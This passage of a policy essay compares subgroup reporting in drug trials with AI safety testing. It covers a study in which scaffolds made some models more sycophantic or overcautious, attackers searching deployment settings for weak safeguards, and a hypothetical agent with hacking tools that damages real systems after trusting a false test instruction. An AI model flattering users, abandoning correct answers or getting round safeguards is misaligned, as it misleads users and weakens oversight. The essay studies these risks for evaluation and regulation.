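Gringras had decided in advance to treat changes of less than 2 points as negligible, and the ReAct and critic scaffolds stayed within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the overall score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. That figure depends on the mix of tests. Map-reduce caused one extra failure for every 5 questions on TruthfulQA and for every 12 on BBQ, but it improved the scores on the other two tests. TruthfulQA and BBQ together made up 62% of the questions. If the four tests had counted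 equally, the drop would have been about 5 points.

The models also differed widely. This table shows the effect of map-reduce on the four tests combined and the share of sycophancy test answers that resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | All tests, change in points | Sycophancy test, direct | Sycophancy test, map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
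| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −8.6 | 42.6% | 45.8% | +3.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.7 | 6.0% | 19.0% | +13.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

On average, map-reduce improved resistance to sycophancy by 2.5 points, but with Opus it dropped by 16.8 points. A company using Opus that relied on the average would have expected a slight improvement. The difference between groups is sharper than in ALLHAT because map-reduce helped some models and harmed others.

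Gringras looked for the cause in the sub-questions that the models wrote when splitting up the task, some of which repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus resisted the user's opinion 46.0% of the time when its sub-questions left these details out, which is close to its direct score, but only 18.7% of the time when they included them. Opus and DeepSeek repeated such details most often, in at least half of their cases, and were the only two models that became more sycophantic. Gringras had not planned this analysis, and the questions that prompted the repetition may have differed from the others in other ways. Developers could test whether removing the user's opinions from sub-questions solves the problem.

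### A small share of the variance

The choice of scaffold explained 0.4% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 19.3% for the choice of test. Even this small share is consistent with a scaffold adding one extra failure in 14 questions.

The 0.4% is the variance between the safe-answer rates in the four settings divided by the total variance. The rates were 72.8%, 72.1%, 72.2% and 65.5%, so the variance between them is about 0.0009. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome that is safe 70.7% of the time is 0.707 × 0.293, or about 0.207. By the same calculation, a drug that doubled patients' risk of death from 1% to 2% would explain less than 0.2% of the variation in who died. Share of variance is a poor guide to the importance of a harm, because most of the variation in yes-or-no outcomes usually lies between individual cases.

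The calculation also averages over models, so opposite effects, like those on Opus and Llama, cancel out and don't count toward the scaffold's share.

Gringras goes further and argues that models' safety rankings vary so much between tests that no composite score is reliable enough for deployment decisions. The estimated reliability was zero on a scale from 0 to 1, but its confidence interval reached 0.75. Four tests are too few to show whether a composite score would be reliable, but its reliability has not been demonstrated for these models and tests.

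### When the setting changes the test

Much of the drop under map-reduce was an artifact of the tests' format. Three of the four tests were multiple choice, but when a model split up a question, it almost never copied the answer options into the parts. Gringras traced 1,285 intermediate steps and found the options in at most 4% of the steps that answered a part. The model therefore usually worked on each part without seeing the options, then had to match its results to one of the original letters.

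Gringras repaired the scaffold so that every part included the options and tried it on a sample of TruthfulQA and BBQ questions. This reversed 89% of the drop for Opus, 73% for Mistral, 64% for DeepSeek and 40% for GPT-5.2. Llama's drop was too small for a useful estimate.

In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of safe answers was higher in the open-ended form, rising from 83.0% to 99.2% on BBQ, from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy and from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA. More lenient grading of open-ended answers is unlikely to explain these increases, because scores on a set of factual questions about AI barely changed and scores on a general knowledge test fell by 9.2 points.

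The BBQ result is hard to interpret. BBQ's multiple-choice version offers "unknown" as an option, and the models sometimes chose a stereotype anyway. This weakens Gringras's argument that multiple choice sometimes forces models to pick a biased answer, whereas open-ended questions let them say that a passage contains too little information. When Gringras required a definite answer to the open-ended questions, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 40%, while GPT-5.2 scored 80% and Opus over 90%. So a near-perfect score in conversation does not show that a model would be unbiased when software requires it to choose between two job applicants.

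A lower score in a new setting can mean that the model behaves worse, that the test no longer works properly, or both. In another example from the study, ReAct appeared to make Gemini 7.0 points less safe on the multiple-choice tests, but it had mainly made the answers harder for the grading software to read. Without the unreadable answers, Gemini was 0.1 points safer with ReAct. On one set of responses, a grader that searched for typical refusal words would have found that map-reduce increased unnecessary refusals by 32.1 points, while an AI judge found an increase of 1.2 points. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an online essay about the study, Gringras recalls that government institutes in three places once got different results from the same mathematics test on the same model, and traced the discrepancy to how they read the answers and how long they allowed the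 answers to be.

A developer needs to know which kind of problem it has. Restoring the missing answer options mostly repairs the test, since few real users type multiple-choice questions. But a scaffold that loses answer options could also lose a sentence about a patient's allergy, which would be dangerous in real use. Even the unreadable answers matter to a company whose product has to read them. Gringras reports results with those answers counted as failures and with them excluded. ALLHAT's analysts faced a similar choice about patients who stopped taking their assigned drug.

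Scaffolds can still make a difference once the format is fixed. With the answer options restored, GPT-5.2 still scored 8.7 points lower under map-reduce than when it answered directly, and DeepSeek scored 10.8 points lower. Splitting the task itself probably caused some of the harm.

The study has other limits:

- The scaffolds were simple versions without search or other tools. A check on commercial frameworks used only 50 questions each, so a 4-point drop under one of them amounts to two answers.
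- A configuration error limited answers in every setting to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), although the plan allowed twice as many for scaffolds. This could have cut some scaffolded answers short.
- Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models. The main conclusions survived when the analysis excluded it.
- The models date from February 2026 or earlier, and the tests did not cover more serious dangers such as help with weapons.

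### Operator instructions and long conversations

Companies that build products on a model, often called operators, usually give it standing instructions. These instructions can make the same model more or less safe. CrowdStrike found that a model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned Tibet, while Afrasyab's prompt halved the share of unsafe medical answers.

Instructions meant to reduce bias can lower a model's accuracy. Gringras tested chains of prompts that told models, with increasing insistence, to check their answers for bias. The strongest version reduced accuracy on BBQ by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). The entire drop came from questions where the passage gave a clear answer, which suggests that the models became too cautious and abandoned correct answers. A neutral chain with the same number of steps had little effect. Similar prompts about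 misconceptions improved every model's score on TruthfulQA, by up to 18.7 points. Operators who add a safety instruction therefore need to test it on their particular model and task.

Test instructions and operator instructions can also interfere with each other. When Gringras put a test's restrictive instructions in the system prompt, GPT-5.2 stopped using the scaffold in all ten trial cases. Gringras then moved the test instructions into the user's message so that the scaffold would work.

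An instruction can also be false. Suppose testers tell a model with hacking tools that everything around it is simulated, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. If the model trusts the instruction over signs that its surroundings are real, it could damage somebody else's systems. A test in which everything really is simulated would not reveal this behaviour, because the evidence would match the instruction. Testers can safely create a conflict between the two by adding signs of a real network to an isolated one.

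There is less evidence on long conversations. Liao and colleagues' simulated users all had 20-turn conversations, so the study cannot show whether length itself made the chatbots more dangerous. Gringras collected answers in a long-context condition but based the main results on the short-context one.

Longer conversations are also more likely to include a harmful reply, even if the model's behaviour never changes, because they contain more replies. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, however long the conversation has lasted, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%, in 20 replies and about 39% in 100. Users still face the 39% risk, so a developer should report it. But to find out whether safety deteriorates during a conversation, testers need the rate per reply at different points. They also need to control for differences between users, since someone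 who talks to a chatbot for six hours may be in a worse state than someone who asks one question. One solution is to randomly attach the same final message to short and long conversations and compare the replies.

### How settings differ from groups of patients

A gap between settings is easier to interpret as cause and effect than a gap between patient groups, because testers can assign an AI model to a setting, but ALLHAT's investigators could not assign a patient's race. Gringras put the same questions to the same models in every setting, so differences in who was asking or what they asked cannot explain the gaps.

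The matched questions also show changes that cancel out. On the factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed whether the answer was correct in 30.9% of cases, but the overall score moved by less than a point. Some of those changes may just reflect models' inconsistency, which could be measured by running the direct setting twice.

In real use, each setting attracts its own users and questions. An experiment that assigns settings removes those differences, so it isolates the effect of the setting but does not predict how much harm will occur there.

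The number of possible settings is also practically unlimited, because their features multiply just as user traits do. Ten sets of instructions, four scaffolds, five sets of tools and three conversation lengths already make 600 combinations. Testers can run fewer tests by varying one feature at a time, but they would miss harms that arise only from a particular combination, such as a long conversation with a tool that remembers the user's opinions. Settings also change after release. An operator can rewrite its instructions overnight, and a result for the old version may not apply to the new one. Medical settings change too, though more slowly. Some cardiologists told Doshi that better treatment since PLATO might explain why later trials had not found the same benefit.

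The importance of a weak setting depends on how much people use it, which outsiders rarely know. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety tests and propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests on one test. About 5 in 10,000 messages in a public collection of chats concerned self-harm, which gives

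0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001

or about one unrefused request per 100,000 messages. If 5% of messages to a counselling service were such requests, the same refusal rate would give about 110 per 100,000. Only the service, and perhaps the model's developer, could supply the 5%. For a model that anyone can download and run privately, even the developer may not know where people use it. The calculation also assumes that the model refuses equally often in both places, which is exactly what a test of each setting would check.

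An operator can often remove a dangerous setting, for instance by disabling a tool or passing the answer options along. Acting then requires less evidence, as it did with aspirin and ticagrelor. A doubtful finding can justify replacing a scaffold with an equally good one, but it would be a poor reason to deny a group of patients a useful drug. The argument is weaker when the setting is valuable. Ending every conversation after ten replies might prevent some harm, but it would also cut off people the chatbot was helping.

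Hostile users can choose the setting in which they try to misuse a model, whereas patients cannot choose their race. Suppose a model has 50 settings, and a harmful request succeeds 30% of the time in one of them and 0.1% of the time in each of the others. The average success rate is about 0.7%, but that is the rate for someone who picks a setting at random. An attacker who knows about the weak setting can succeed 30% of the time. For deliberate misuse, the worst setting therefore matters more than the average, even if few ordinary users encounter it.

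### Whether publishing weak settings helps attackers

If a table shows that a model's safeguards fail in one setting, attackers can learn from it which setting to target. This objection to detailed reporting hardly arises with drugs.

Secrecy would protect the imaginary model more if its weak setting were harder to find. An attacker who tried a harmful request ten times in each of the 50 settings would have a 97% chance of at least one success in the weak one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). That would take 500 attempts, which software can make quickly. Secrecy would offer little protection against such a search unless the developer detected and blocked it. It would help more if the weakness depended on a combination that few people would think to try, or if checking whether each answer worked required expensive equipment.

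Secrecy also does harm, because operators cannot avoid a weakness they don't know about. If the developer alone knew that map-reduce made Opus more sycophantic, other companies would keep using it in their products.

The objection is weak for harms that nobody seeks. If a chatbot becomes more sycophantic in long conversations, its users gain nothing by exploiting this, and in most cases neither does anyone else. The objection is much stronger for help with weapons or cyberattacks, where one success could injure many people. It is strongest when a model's weights are public, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

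Gringras took a similar approach, releasing the study's code, data and prompts but leaving dangerous capabilities out of the tests to avoid demonstrating new attacks. This protects against misuse, but it means the study didn't test whether scaffolds weaken the most important safeguards. A developer could instead test those safeguards in every setting, publish the number of settings tested and the worst failure rate, and give the details only to affected operators and a regulator until it has fixed the problem. Outsiders would then know that a serious weakness existed without learning how to exploit it, although they would have to trust the developer or the regulator about which setting was responsible.

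## What reporting rules require of drug trials and AI systems

In 1993, Congress began requiring American clinical trials to break down results by group, so there are three decades of evidence on how such rules work. Few AI laws require anything similar, and several of those that do address discrimination rather than safety.

### NIH and "valid analysis"

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's main funder of medical research and includes the institute that sponsored ALLHAT. The NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 requires NIH to include women and members of minority groups in the research it funds. When a trial includes them, NIH must also ensure that the trial's design allows a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects them differently from other participants.

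NIH's *Revision* (2025), the current policy, defines a valid analysis as an unbiased one, meaning that on average it gives the correct difference between groups. Investigators must assign members of each group to treatments by a fair method such as randomisation, judge the outcomes without bias and use proper statistics to compare the effects. The analysis does not need high statistical power.

That last point makes the requirement easy to meet. Suppose a trial of 2,000 people includes 100 from a minority group, with 50 on each drug, and three of the 50 on each drug have a stroke. The relative risk is 1.00, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 4.7. The analysis is valid by NIH's definition, even though this group's risk of stroke could be four times as high on the new drug as on the old one.

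NIH requires more when there is already reason to suspect that groups respond differently. Before a phase 3 trial, the large kind that can change medical practice, investigators must review the earlier evidence. For example, if it strongly suggests that men and women respond differently, the trial must address a separate primary question for each sex and recruit enough of both to answer it. If the evidence strongly suggests no difference, NIH encourages but does not require a breakdown of results by group. If the evidence doesn't point strongly either way, the trial needs enough participants from each group for a valid analysis, but it doesn't need high statistical power. In all cases, NIH does not accept cost as a reason to leave a group out.

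For years, NIH only encouraged researchers to include subgroup results in journal articles, so they could plan an analysis and never publish it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required them to submit the results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. NIH's 2017 notice, *Amendment*, adds that the agency must consider an institution's record of compliance when it awards future grants.

The 2025 revision followed an executive order on sex and gender. It mainly replaced "sex/gender" with "sex" and updated the racial categories. It kept the duties to analyse and report, which NIH (2026) restated in May 2026.

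Savage and Panofsky blame the 1993 Act for building racial thinking into medical research, arguing that it in effect instructed NIH-funded studies, including ALLHAT, to find and publish racial differences. But the Act requires studies to examine whether a difference exists, and a clear finding of no difference satisfies it. It also had little chance to influence ALLHAT, because NIH's guidelines applied to proposals submitted after June 1994, and Savage and Panofsky themselves say the trial began in August 1993. Their criticism is stronger for later trials, because a law that names race steers researchers towards race and away from traits such as income that might explain more.

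### What drug companies must show the FDA

The FDA's rules cover the trials that companies run to get a drug approved. The agency had encouraged subgroup analyses since the 1980s, but it found that in about half of applications, companies still did not look consistently for differences between groups. The FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications* (1998) therefore requires companies to present both safety and effectiveness data by gender, age and race. When appropriate, they must do the same for other groups, such as patients with kidney failure. During development, they must also report each year how many people from each group have enrolled, so that gaps show up early.

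The rule applies only to data a company has already collected. It does not require extra studies or a minimum number of participants from any group.

Most of the 13 comments on the proposal supported it, but two criticised the whole idea. One warned that it would replace a largely theoretical risk of missing true differences with a real risk of false alarms. The FDA replied that companies should look for differences large enough to matter to patients. They could display smaller differences without analysing them further, and the drug's label would not ordinarily include these. The agency also agreed that subgroup analyses usually belonged in a summary of all the trials together, which gives larger groups. That is sensible as long as analysts first compare patients within each trial, since simply adding up the rosiglitazone trials hid a possible harm.

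The other critic called the rule "relatively meaningless", because a company that had collected no data on a group would have nothing to present. The FDA addressed that problem only in its guidelines, which recommend testing a drug on the kinds of people who will take it. However, the FDA can refuse to review an application that does not properly analyse safety and effectiveness by sex, according to *Women and Minorities Guidance Requirements* (2025) from HHS, its parent department.

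In section 907 of a 2012 law, Congress told the FDA to find out how well these rules were working. The agency examined 72 applications for products approved in 2011. According to the FDA's *Action Plan to Enhance the Collection and Availability of Demographic Subgroup Data* (2014), every application for a drug or biological product described the participants by age, race and sex, as did most applications for medical devices. The extent to which companies analysed results by group varied by product type, because regulations required this analysis for drugs and biological products but not for devices. This is modest evidence that binding rules change behaviour. The plan listed 27 actions, such as training reviewers and updating guidance. Section 907 placed duties on the FDA rather than on companies.

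Since 2015 the FDA has also published *Drug Trials Snapshots*, short public summaries of who took part in the trials of each new drug and whether benefits or side effects differed between groups. For the 50 novel drugs approved in 2024, the FDA counted about 31,000 trial participants, an average of 620 per drug. If a tenth of them were Black, the average Snapshot would cover 62 Black patients, while ALLHAT's comparison of lisinopril and chlorthalidone included 8,579. The FDA publishes a Snapshot within 30 days of a drug's approval and does not update it. ALLHAT reported its results about 15 years after lisinopril's approval, so a Snapshot for lisinopril could not have included them.

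A 2022 law went further and required companies to set enrolment goals for different groups in "diversity action plans". Pink Sheet's *US FDA May Scrap Clinical Study Report Disclosure For New Drug Approvals* reported in 2025 that the FDA had removed its draft guidance on these plans from its website to comply with the executive order on gender. The final version was due by 26 June that year, but its future was uncertain.

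### How well researchers comply

Researchers have been better at describing who took part in trials than at reporting what happened to each group. *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs* looked at 341 trials behind drugs approved from 2017 to 2023 and found that the FDA's Drug Trials Snapshots gave enrolment figures for all four of the largest racial and ethnic groups in 85% of the trials.

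Results by group are much rarer. *Inclusion, analysis, and reporting of sex and race/ethnicity in clinical trials* examined 86 federally funded trials published in leading journals in 2009, fifteen years after NIH's guidelines took effect. Of the 56 that included both men and women, 75% reported no outcomes by sex, and 64% of all the trials had no analysis by race or ethnicity.

Later studies cover a wider range of trials, including many that NIH did not fund. *An Evaluation of Social Determinants of Health in Atrial Fibrillation Research* found that only 32.1% of 240 trials from 2014 to 2024 reported participants' race, and 12.5% used it in the analysis. Reporting did not improve over the decade. *Recruitment, retention and reporting of variables related to ethnic diversity*, a review of reviews, describes 286 prostate cancer trials, of which 69.2% reported race but only about 3% analysed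 outcomes by it. Some of these trials were probably too small for a useful breakdown, but they could still have published counts for each group.

Mandatory reporting seems to help. The Milken Institute, a think tank, compared trials that finished in the three years before and after two new federal reporting requirements. The share that reported participants' ethnicity rose from 14.4% to 23.9%, and it rose faster among NIH-funded trials, to which both requirements applied. Even so, about three-quarters of the later trials did not report it.

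Enforcement has been weak. In 2015 the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that NIH kept no summary data on whether researchers had planned or carried out analyses by sex. Officials relied on individual programme staff to check, but those staff had no required place to record what they found. NHLBI, the institute that sponsored ALLHAT, reports that all of its phase 3 trials from 2022 to 2024 had a plan for valid analysis, but a plan is much easier to produce than a result. Heidt reports in *NIH Fails to Enforce Rules for Reporting Clinical Trial Results* that an inspector general found NIH had failed to ensure timely results from roughly half of the trials examined for 2019 and 2020. NIH had even let some of the researchers responsible start new trials, which undermines the threat of losing future grants.

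A separate 2016 NIH policy calls for researchers to take sex into account when they design, analyse and report studies. Eglovitch (2026), in *Fewer than half of NIH-funded studies analyze sex differences*, reports that only 44% of 574 studies published from 2017 to 2024 analysed results by sex. Northwestern University's *Fewer than half of NIH-funded studies break down findings by sex* points out that the policy lets researchers study one sex if they have a reason, as with prostate cancer. The other 56% therefore didn't necessarily break the policy.

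Many medical AI studies also fail to report participants' sex or race, and errors can't be broken down by race if nobody recorded it. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 48.9% of 90 NIH-funded AI studies reported participants' sex and 45.6% reported their race. Race reporting rose from 11% of studies in 2020 to 72% in 2021, then fell to 18% in 2022.

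### Hawaii's lawsuit over Plavix

Lawsuits can punish a company for hiding a subgroup harm even if no rule required it to publish a particular table. The best-known example concerns clopidogrel, the older of the two drugs in the PLATO trial, sold by Bristol-Myers Squibb and Sanofi as Plavix. Clopidogrel does little until liver enzymes convert it into its active form. Some people inherit two weak copies of the gene for one of these enzymes, so the drug protects them less against blood clots. According to the drug's label, they make up about 2% of white patients, 4% of Black patients and 14% of Chinese patients. In 2010 the FDA added a boxed warning about the drug's weaker effect in these people.

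Hawaii, where a large share of the population has Asian or Pacific Islander ancestry, sued the two companies in 2014 under its consumer protection law. The state argued that they had known for years that Plavix worked poorly in some patients, failed to warn doctors and avoided research that might have hurt sales. In 2021 a judge ordered them to pay $834 million, but the state's Supreme Court set that penalty aside in 2023 and sent the case back. A second judge imposed a $916 million penalty in 2024, and the companies settled for $700 million in 2025. They have maintained throughout that the drug is safe and effective for patients of any race.

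The complaint about clopidogrel, like the one about lisinopril in ALLHAT, was that it protected some patients less well, not that it injured them directly. Hawaii could seek penalties for the companies' conduct without proving that the drug had failed any particular patient. The relevant subgroup was also defined by genetics. Most Asian patients do not have two weak copies of the gene and some white patients do, so a warning based on ancestry alone would have misled many people.

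If a company is liable only for harms it knows about, it has a reason not to look for others. Hawaii tried to address this by arguing that the companies had avoided research, but the case settled, so no final ruling established that argument. Requiring companies to run and publish the analysis would address the problem more directly.

### AI laws on discrimination and safety

Discrimination rules usually compare what different groups receive from a system, such as job interviews or loans, while safety rules concern how much harm the system does. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice equally often to every group could pass a discrimination test, and one that harmed few people in any group could fail because of a small difference between groups.

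New York City's Local Law 144 is a pure discrimination rule. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor check them every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

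If a tool selects 20% of white men and 12% of Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.60. The law sets no minimum ratio. A tool that chose candidates at random would score close to 1.00 for every group, so the ratio doesn't measure whether the tool works. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids unstable figures but omits the small groups that an average hides most easily.

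Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found audits from 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The city enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

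Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. Its original version required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Federal policy has moved the other way. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone. In a second order, in December 2025, he criticised Colorado's law by name and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

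The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring what ALLHAT reported, because it covers a system's performance for different groups. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where appropriate, its "performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom it is meant to be used. Annex IV requires the technical file that developers keep for regulators to include the overall expected accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons". Article 9 requires developers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, but it does not require a separate test result for each.

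These duties apply to uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Having some users who are children or in distress does not make a general chatbot high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties until December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. No developer has yet had to comply, and nobody knows how regulators will interpret "where appropriate".

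The most capable general-purpose models come under Article 55 of the Act instead, which requires their developers to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in 2025 sets out one way to comply and names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the code agree to test for these risks with tools and scaffolds like those the model will have in use, and to report the results to the EU's AI Office. The code therefore takes some account of deployment context, but it does not require a separate table for each kind of user. That makes sense for weapons but less so for manipulation, because some people are more vulnerable to it than others.

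Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, show how much a model's scores on these four risks depend on how results are summarized. They tested 18 models on several versions of 1,188 items, rewording the request in four ways and then embedding it in a simulated work setting. Readers can see each model's average score or a worst-case score, which counts only the lowest result for each item. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages.

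Part of that drop comes from chance rather than a hidden weakness, because the lowest of several results is nearly always below their average. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of responding safely to each version of every item. It would pass all five versions of an item only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so its worst-case score would be 31 points below its average even though no version was harder than any other. To find a weak setting, testers would need to average the results for each version separately. The worst-case score is more useful for estimating the danger from someone who keeps rewording a harmful request until it works.

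Two other sets of rules come closer to requiring safety results by group. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. The guidance, which is not legally binding, recommends reporting performance separately by sex, age, race, disease severity, hospital and equipment. A 2025 California law on companion chatbots adds protections for users the operator knows are minors. From July 2027, it also requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count will be hard to interpret without the number of users in crisis, since a rise could mean either more distress or better detection.

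### What AI developers publish

In late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published some safety results broken down by type of conversation, language or setting, although no law specified which breakdowns to use. Their reports differ so much that readers can hardly compare them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, separated conversations about self-harm, other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance on the chatbot. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so 9% is not the failure rate for ordinary users. With 1,000 independent cases, the margin of error on the 91% is about 2 percentage points. If 50 of the conversations involved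 teenagers, the margin for that group would be about 8 points.

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, from December 2025, reported results separately for single messages and longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer conversations. The failure rate was ten times as high in the longer conversations, which the 98.6% figure alone would not have shown. Length may not be the only cause of the difference, because the two tests used different material.

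Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro has one line for safety in text conversations and another for safety across multiple languages. Both give only the change from the previous model, so readers can't tell how often the new model gave unsafe answers in any language. The multilingual line is also an average across languages, so an improvement in French could hide a decline in Urdu.

OpenAI's categories describe conversation topics rather than users. Results for conversations about self-harm are useful, but they can't show whether the same reply is riskier for a 14-year-old than for an adult. The outside tests developers could use do little to fill this gap. Yu and colleagues classified only 5 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed as covering well-documented problems that testers tend to neglect, a category that includes unequal harm to vulnerable groups. They also found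 that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, that benchmarks typically gave no confidence intervals, and that only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

### Proposals for better reports

Before large chatbots existed, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a standard format for reporting AI results by group. It suggested that every model come with a short document describing its intended uses and its performance for different groups, combinations of groups and conditions. Developers adopted the name and much of the format, but the Gemini 3 Pro model card leaves out the detailed results by group that were central to the original idea.

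Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try to make published scores traceable without asking developers to fill in another form. Their software collects results from existing sources and places each one in a hierarchy: a family of tests, a collection within that family, an individual test, a part of that test (a "split") and the scoring rule. A reader who sees a high score for mathematics can find out whether it came from algebra, geometry or a mixture. For safety tests, a split could be one type of risk or one language.

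They applied this to more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found large gaps:

- 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the permitted length of the answer.
- For the typical test, only 10.7% of the recommended documentation was available.
- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test.
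- When more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

The last finding suggests that comparing groups across reports can be misleading. If one organisation publishes a model's safety score in English and another publishes the same model's score in Swahili, a gap of a few points could easily come from differences in their methods, so both languages need to go through the same test.

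Reuel and colleagues' system can organise only published results, so it has the same limitation as the FDA's 1998 rule. If a developer never tested a model on teenagers, the card can only show that the result is missing.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) sets out a proposal, first put forward in 2025, to let anyone affected by an AI system report a bad experience to its developer, to an organisation that uses it (such as a hospital) or to an outside body. The recipient would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern emerged. One model is the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, where repeated reports of the same problem can prompt an investigation, as happened with heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination.

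A pattern can also be a subgroup with unusually many reports. Suppose that people who write to a chatbot in Spanish make up 10% of its users but submit 40% of the reports of dangerous medical advice. They are then six times as likely as other users to report a problem:

(40% ÷ 10%) ÷ (60% ÷ 90%) = 6

Their actual risk could be higher or lower than the reports suggest, because groups differ in how readily they report. If Spanish speakers who receive bad advice are half as likely as others to report it, a sixfold difference in report rates means a twelvefold difference in risk. Such a system is therefore more useful for spotting possible harm than for measuring it.

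Its advantage is that nobody has to choose the groups in advance. Dai and colleagues cite the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI missed the problem before release but withdrew the update within days of complaints spreading on social media. The flattery affected many kinds of user and produced funny, alarming screenshots. A fault that affected only people taking a particular medicine would probably attract far less attention. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

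### Cost and box-ticking

Three of the comments on the FDA's proposed demographic rule objected that an annual count of trial participants by age, gender and race would cost too much. The FDA called the cost negligible because companies already had the information. Cost is a stronger objection when a rule requires new data, because a drug trial has to recruit, treat and follow every extra patient.

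Testing an AI system on more groups is far cheaper than enlarging a drug trial. About 4,700 cases per group are enough to tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. If generating and grading each conversation cost ten cents, testing 20 groups would cost about $9,400. Most of the expense is in writing realistic cases for each group and having experts check the grades, particularly in languages that few of the developer's staff speak. Even that might be difficult for a small company adapting another developer's model, but the original developer could do much of the work once for everybody.

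Paperwork is also a burden. Reuel and colleagues note that forms and checklists make teams repeat work they have already done for a model card, and that developers have mostly not adopted them. They propose letting software fill in whatever it can find and leave the rest visibly blank. The blank fields also put some pressure on developers without requiring a regulator to inspect every report.

The objection that reporting rules encourage box-ticking is harder to answer, because experience in medicine partly supports it. An institute can have a valid plan for every trial while half of NIH's results arrive late, and an employer in New York can avoid an audit by deciding that the law doesn't apply to its software. An AI developer could likewise publish a reassuring table of twenty groups with only 30 cases in each. By the rule of three, a group with no harmful answers in 30 cases could still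 have a harm rate of nearly 10%.

Requiring developers to publish the number of cases and the confidence interval for each group would expose that trick with almost no extra work. Section 907 and the comptroller's audit in New York suggest a further remedy: having someone other than the reports' writers check whether they meet the rules. Neither remedy helps if developers choose not to test the groups most likely to have bad results. One way round this, based on NIH's three levels, is to require a large, separate test for a group when earlier evidence pointed to a serious difference. For groups without such evidence, a developer would only have to publish counts.
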